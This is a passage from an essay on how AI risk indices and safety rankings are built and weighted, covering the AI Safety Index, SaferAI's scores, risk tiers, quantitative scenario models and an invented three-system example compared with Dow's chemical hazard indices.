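| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
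| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six domains have equal weight, but the experts decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. If they weighted the indicators equally, each of the four in existential safety would count for about 4.2% of the total and each of the ten in information sharing for about 1.7%. A company's strategy for controlling superintelligent AI would then count 2.5 times as much as its openness about system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. That difference seems too small for an index concerned with extinction, though the experts may well have weighted the indicators differently.

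When experts choose the weights, they can account for things a fixed formula would miss, such as a policy that looks good on paper but that the company ignores. However, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The order at the top hardly depends on the weights. Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in every domain, though the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment. OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind in every domain. The order is less certain lower down. Alibaba Cloud has the same grades as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, yet Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01 because companies with the same letter grade can have different underlying scores. I'd treat those two as tied.

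These grades don't show that Anthropic's models are the least hazardous. The institute's own report describes how Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks on major operating systems and browsers, in some cases for less than $50 a run. DeepSeek got an F overall, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. A company can earn a better grade by publishing a detailed safety framework or paying for good tests, but neither makes its model less able to write an attack.

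A high grade may even go with a high hazard, because a company with a very capable model has more to test and more reason to publish a framework. That is sensible in a ranking of how careful companies are, but a regulator who used the same ranking to decide which company's systems to leave alone could end up ignoring the most dangerous ones.

The grades are also an incomplete measure of risk. The institute couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Stolen weights could make most of a company's other safeguards irrelevant. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. DHS similarly assumed that the distances reported for toxic clouds were correct, and about half turned out to be wrong.

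A company can change its grade without changing its model. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment in the summer. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) published the results of independent tests that DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia designed the tests and interpreted them, DeepSeek had no veto, and the fee didn't depend on the findings. Some reviewers worry about developers paying their evaluators, but the panel might reasonably raise DeepSeek's grade next time for commissioning the tests, even though testing a model doesn't make it less hazardous.

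The indicators include answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies didn't do, and endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it's safe. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, though that doesn't make the grades wrong. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk.

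Comparisons over time also need care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and an expert joined the panel. xAI fell from a D to an F between the two. Its record, which includes reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of children, may explain some of the fall, but so may the new indicators or its failure to answer the survey, and the grades alone don't show how much each contributed.

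### SaferAI's fixed weights

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria and gives the reasoning for all 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

SaferAI uses fixed weights at several levels, so a reader can see how much each judgment matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows part of an earlier version. Identifying risks counts for 25% of the total. Within that, dealing with known risks counts for 40%, and half of that depends on how well the company covers risks described in the literature. This criterion therefore counts for 5% of the total (25% × 40% × 50%).

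Meta scored highest for identifying risks in that version, with 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 28% and OpenAI with 27%, even though Anthropic did much better than Meta on known risks, with 30% to 13%. Neither company scored anything for searching for unknown risks, which has a weight of 20%. Meta's lead came from the remaining 40% of the weight, most of which is for threat modelling, or working out how a harm could come about. The published totals imply that Meta scored about 70% there and Anthropic about 40%.

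If SaferAI had given known risks 60% and threat modelling 20%, Anthropic would have led by about 26% to 22%. Anthropic takes the lead once the weight for known risks is just over 50%. Publishing the weights doesn't make a ranking less arbitrary, but it lets readers check in a few minutes how the ranking depends on them. They can't do this with the institute's confidential grades.

A good framework is only a promise, and companies can weaken it later. Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. A company may also write a very thorough framework because it expects its models to be hazardous.

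### CORTEX and the risk report card

CORTEX, from 2025, is one of two academic proposals that come closer to engineering practice. It sorts more than 1,200 events from the AI Incident Database into 29 kinds of vulnerability. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for factors such as regulation, technical exposure and where people use the system. A simulation estimates how uncertain the final score is.

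Incident data gives CORTEX a firmer starting point than opinion alone. But most recorded incidents are ordinary failures, such as biased decisions and false information, so they are much better evidence about a hospital's scheduling software than about a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The adjustments also introduce the kind of judgments that the incident data was supposed to replace.

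The other proposal adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use, to AI. An assessor works through ways a system could cause harm, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and collects the estimates in a report card. Because there are no failure rates for AI catastrophes, two careful assessors could produce very different report cards for the same system, but they would at least disagree about something definite, such as the chance of a certain number of deaths.

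### Do the scores agree?

The scores are surprisingly consistent for some developers. The table compares results from late 2025, when three of the rankings covered models or evidence from roughly the same period. A dash means there was no usable result.

| Developer | Concordia's Risk Index | Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consistently low | Claude Opus 4.5 safest | C+ |
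| OpenAI | Consistently low | – | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | – | Gemini 3 Pro ninth | C |
| xAI | Sharp rise in loss of control | – | D |
| DeepSeek | Rose, then fell in three domains | – | D |
| Alibaba | Rose, then fell in three domains | – | D- |

Anthropic scores well everywhere, OpenAI scores well wherever it has a result, and xAI scores badly. One plausible explanation is that companies with good safety practices produce better-behaved models. It would be odd if work on safeguards had no effect on tests of them.

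But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores share benchmarks and indicators. Concordia and the Center for AI Safety both use MASK. The AI Safety Index uses the Center's safety benchmarks to grade current harms and SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks. If MASK measured honesty poorly, several scores could be wrong in the same direction.

Google came third of eight companies in the AI Safety Index, but Gemini 3 Pro came only ninth in the Center's ranking. The two places aren't directly comparable, since one developer can have several models in the Center's ranking. Still, Google's index score includes credit for things like its safety research and published framework, which don't affect how often Gemini lies under pressure.

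The agreement also disappears when models are ranked by hazard. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came first and second on the Center's tests of general capability, so a hazard ranking based on those tests would put them next to each other, but the Center's Risk Index puts them eight places apart.

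## A trial AI index and ways to rank without one

The choices behind an index are easier to judge when the index is small enough to check by hand, so this one covers only three invented systems. P is a closed model that anyone can use through its developer's website. Q is somewhat weaker, but its developer has published the weights. R is the most capable, and only its developer's staff can use it.

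Suppose experts score each system from 1 to 10 on capability, how widely people can access it, and how much autonomy its users grant it. The misuse score is capability times access, and the loss-of-control score is capability times autonomy. The index is the average of the two scores.

| System | Capability | Access | Autonomy | Misuse | Loss of control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, public and closed | 9 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 54 | 45 |
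| Q, open-weight | 7 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 35 | **52.5** |
| R, internal only | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

Q ranks first, 2.5 points ahead of R.

### How little it takes to change the leader

Averaging gives misuse and loss of control equal weights. Other weights produce four different orders.

| Weight on loss of control | Order, highest score first |
|---|---|
| Below 42% | Q, P, R |
| 42% to 52% | Q, R, P |
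| 52% to 64% | R, Q, P |
| Above 64% | R, P, Q |

An expert who gives loss of control a weight of 50% would rank Q first, while one who gives it 55% would rank R first. It's hard to imagine evidence that could settle a difference of five percentage points. The aggregation rule also changes the ranking, as it did for the chemical routes. Ranking by each system's higher score puts R first, but the geometric mean puts R last, with a score of 30 compared with 44 for P and 49 for Q.

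Experts scoring from 1 to 10 will often disagree by a point, which is enough to change which system ranks first. R takes first place if any of Q's three inputs drops by a point, or if R's access or autonomy rises by one. Those are 5 of the 15 possible one-point changes. Two errors could put P first, since it would score 54 with an access of 5 and an autonomy of 7.

Because the inputs multiply, a one-point error changes a score proportionally more when the input is low. Raising R's access from 1 to 2 doubles its misuse score. The rating of 1 also depends on R's weights staying secret. If a thief published them, R's access would rise to 10 and its misuse score to 100, and R would lead on both scores.

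Access affects risk, not hazard, so this index mixes the two. A strict hazard index would use only capability and autonomy. R scores highest on both, P second and Q lowest, so any weights would give the same order. The rankings in this example disagree only because of access. Access still matters, because far more people could misuse Q, but a regulator would learn more from separate rankings for hazard, led by R, and misuse, led by Q.

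### What dominance can settle

Some comparisons hold under any weights. Suppose the regulator adds S, an older public model with a capability of 5 and the same access and autonomy as P. S scores 20 for misuse and 30 for loss of control. P and Q each score higher than S on both measures, so they dominate it, and a regulator with too few testers could reasonably test S after them.

S and R are harder to compare. R scores much higher than S on loss of control (90 to 30) but lower on misuse (10 to 20). S outranks R only if loss of control gets less than about 14% of the weight. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it should be higher than that, and then R ranks above S as well. P, Q and R remain unordered, forming a frontier like Concordia's, because each beats each of the others on one score.

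P's lead over S is firmer than Q's lead over S. P scores at least as high as S on all three inputs, so relabelling the levels can't reverse their order. But S has slightly more autonomy than Q, and Q gets the higher loss-of-control score only because its greater capability makes up for the difference. If S's capability were 6, its loss-of-control score would be 36, one more than Q's, and Q would no longer dominate S.

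Dominance also settles fewer comparisons as the number of scores grows. If the scores were unrelated, one system would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two scores, a quarter with three, and one in 16 with five. Correlations between AI scores should raise those shares, but a company that disliked its place could still try to change it by proposing another score on which its system did well.

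### Separate tiers for each kind of harm

Most AI companies that set thresholds have separate ones for biology and hacking, which avoids weighing one against the other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies had published by that December. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Microsoft rates a model as low, medium, high or critical in each area. OpenAI uses two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

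Two details in these rules would also improve an index. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical threats with the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline fixed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to include at least one tier that their model hasn't reached, which leaves room at the top of the scale.

The invented systems could also be sorted into tiers. In the next table, a score below 25 is low, 25 to 49 is medium, 50 to 74 is high, and 75 or more is critical.

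| System | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| P | Medium | High |
| Q | High | Medium |
| R | Low | Critical |
| S | Low | Medium |

These tiers are more useful to a regulator than totals of 45, 52.5 and 50. R needs closer supervision or less autonomy. Nobody can recall Q's weights, so a regulator would do better to strengthen the defences of its likely targets.

The drawback of tiers is that they don't settle whether to test Q or R first. A regulator could start with the system with the highest tier, which is R. But that rule treats "critical" for loss of control as worse than "high" for misuse, so it's the same as taking the maximum, and the boundaries between tiers now act as the weights. Lowering the critical boundary for misuse from 75 to 70 would tie Q with R.

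Tiers from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" covers meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's "High" includes help to someone with a science or engineering education, and its "Critical" includes a model that makes things much easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI could therefore rate a model "High" that Microsoft would rate "Critical".

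An Oxford group has tried to work out what a common standard would look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The group would base tiers on expected harm where possible. In their invented example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

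They think this approach suits cyberattacks best, because organisations already report incidents and smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones. Where numbers aren't possible, they would base the tiers on scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that has fully come true and lower tiers for partial signs of it. Where scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on capabilities. They doubt that anyone can yet estimate how severe a loss of control would be, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

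This makes sense within each domain, but it doesn't allow comparisons between domains. A regulator might have a percentage chance of serious damage from hacking and a list of warning signs for loss of control, with no way to convert one into the other.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that a system just below a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is poor and in the more dangerous tiers. With a five-point buffer, Q's misuse score of 70 would count as critical. A buffer is a sensible way to handle one-point errors if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous system, but it makes the ranking coarser because more systems share the top tier.

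Someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public to make that decision, because a company under pressure from competitors has reasons to set the limit too high.

### Estimating harm in real units

A scenario model aims to estimate harm in deaths or dollars, which an index can't do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to such a model, not its result. The modeller first sets out the steps between an AI system's ability and the harm, then estimates how likely and how damaging they are.

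SaferAI has developed a detailed version. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) pick scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They do this for attackers with and without AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

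These invented figures apply the method to one kind of cyberattack.

| Factor | No AI | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $36 million | $100 million |

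P adds $16 million a year and Q adds $80 million, five times as much. Nobody could conclude that from the misuse scores of 36 and 70. A regulator could also compare the $80 million with the cost of better defences, or later check the prediction against reported losses.

In the full method, experts give a best guess for each number, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. They then discuss and revise their answers. They repeat this for several levels of AI ability, each represented by a benchmark task, so that a new model's test results can be turned into an estimate without starting again. Finally, a computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges and calculates how the total varies.

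A single scenario can have tens of numbers to estimate at five levels of ability. Murray and colleagues found that this could take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they tried using language models instead. Human experts went through the full procedure for only one scenario, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper with the cyber results.

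The language models' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. But the models rated AI systems that had mastered a standard hacking benchmark as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did. The lower ratings may have been right, because the benchmark consists of contest puzzles. The disagreement is still awkward, because regulators worry most about the systems that master a benchmark.

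Multiplying probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, as multiplying Dow's loss control credits does. Suppose an attack has two steps that each succeed 10% of the time. If they're independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If both depend on the same skill, so that anyone who manages one manages the other, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and that most current models assume independence without much justification.

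Rare disasters are another weak point. Suppose a scenario usually causes $10 million in damage a year, but causes $100 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is about $1 billion a year, so an expert who considered only a typical year would give an estimate about a hundred times too low. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably understates the total risk in cases like this, that rare disasters need separate models, and that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common before. Both limits matter more for catastrophes than for everyday cybercrime.

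The method can't yet rank R, the system that leads the index on loss of control. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover that risk, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, where they can start from past losses. The invented figures rank Q above P for one kind of attack and omit R.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with another way to build a model with units, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each combination. It handles related steps better but can need a great many probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024.

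In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask for less precision in the estimates behind their risk report card. Their assessors use bands that span orders of magnitude, which seems an honest way to treat a catastrophe that has never happened. But if a band runs from a 0.1% to a 1% chance, two systems in it could differ almost tenfold in risk, and the method wouldn't show which was worse.

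Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on which of these structures suits which AI risk. If one lab used a scenario model and another a Bayesian network, comparing their results would itself require research. The baseline is also getting harder to estimate, because soon few attackers will work without AI.

These papers make a good case that units are worth having, but they aren't independent of one another. Two SaferAI researchers, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, co-wrote the method, the Oxford memo, the workshop paper and the paper by Touzet and colleagues.

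### What became of Dow's index

Dow faced the same choice between an index and a scenario model, and its Risk Analysis Screening Tool (RAST) does both. In 2015 Dow donated RAST and the teaching material behind it, Chemical Hazards Engineering Fundamentals (CHEF), to two industry bodies, including the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE.

RAST is an Excel workbook in which an engineer enters the chemical, the equipment, the operating conditions and the distance to nearby people. CCPS's *Risk Analysis Screening Tool (RAST) User's Manual* (2020) lists the Fire and Explosion Index and the Chemical Exposure Index among the workbook's components. Both indices need very little information, so the engineer can calculate them early. The workbook then uses the same data to suggest accident scenarios and estimate how far each would reach and how often it might happen.

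Each frequency estimate comes from multiplying a few numbers. If a valve fails once in ten years, the leak ignites one time in ten, and the protective system fails one time in a hundred, a fire should happen about once in 10,000 years. The engineer compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate, and adds protection if it's too high. RAST gives frequencies only to the nearest power of ten and assumes the failures are independent, as many AI models do.

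Dow's older index is therefore still used as a first screen. CCPS's *CHEF Manual* (2020) calls it a relative ranking method, used to find the parts of a plant that deserve further study, and describes scenarios separately. CCPS's *The Risk Analysis Screening Tool (RAST) User Manual* (2025) suggests that a company might, for example, require a quantitative study when the fire index reaches 128 or the exposure index reaches 200.

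The index can mislead even as a trigger for quantitative study. RAST's quick version is usually within 5% to 10% of the full calculation, so a unit that should score 135 could score 122 and miss that study.

The exposure index has an advantage over the fire index because each point stands for about ten metres of distance from a release. In the manual's example, a tank holding about 64 tonnes of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, scores 170 if a nearby fire makes it vent vapour, which would stay above an emergency planning limit for 1,702 metres. An overfilled tank scores 83, with a distance of 826 metres, so the release with about twice the score reaches about twice as far. Designers can give an index units by building it around a physical quantity, but nobody has found one for AI that works like distance.

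CCPS also says the scenario results should be consistent enough to compare with each other, but are "not necessarily certain or accurate". The limits used to decide which hazards need further attention are on hidden worksheets, where a company's administrator can change them, so an engineer who fills in the visible pages might never see them.

### The case for keeping an index

Scenario models have some of the same weaknesses as an index, even though their results have units. PHMSA prefers models with units for pipelines, but pipeline operators have failure records to estimate from. In an AI model, the number of groups that would attempt an attack is a judgement, just as P's score of 4 for access is. If each of the four factors in the cyberattack example were double its true value, the result would be 16 times too high. People could easily trust that result more than an index score because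 it is in dollars.

Scenario models can also contain hidden weights. Suppose one model estimates that misuse of Q would cause 2 deaths and $200 million of damage a year, and another estimates that loss of control of R would cause 5 deaths and $50 million of damage a year. To rank them, someone has to put a value on a life. At $10 million, roughly what US agencies use, Q is worse, with total harm of $220 million against $100 million for R. Above $50 million, R is worse. The value of a life is therefore a weight too, though at least people have debated it openly for decades.

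Another weight comes from the choice of scenarios. Nobody can model every possible attack, so Murray and colleagues suggest scaling up from a few representative ones when setting a threshold. If an analyst decides that one scenario stands for a tenth of all misuse, they multiply its estimate by ten. If the right share is a fifth, the total is double what it should be. Readers could easily overlook that decision in a long technical appendix, whereas they can quickly find and change the weights in the trial index.

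The index is also faster to use. A team could score P, Q and R in an afternoon once it had the test results. At a month of expert work per scenario, a regulator could still be estimating the danger from a closed model when an equally capable one became free to download. Linking scenarios to benchmarks would speed up later estimates, but only until new systems got full marks on those benchmarks.

This suggests using an index as RAST does, to decide which systems get a scenario model, but it doesn't make the index's 2.5-point gap between Q and R meaningful. The trigger should apply to each score separately. With a trigger of 50 on either score, P, Q and R would qualify and S would not. A trigger of 50 on the average would leave out P, despite its score of 54 for loss of control. The regulator should also model a few low-scoring systems chosen at random, because otherwise it would have little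 chance of discovering what the index misses.
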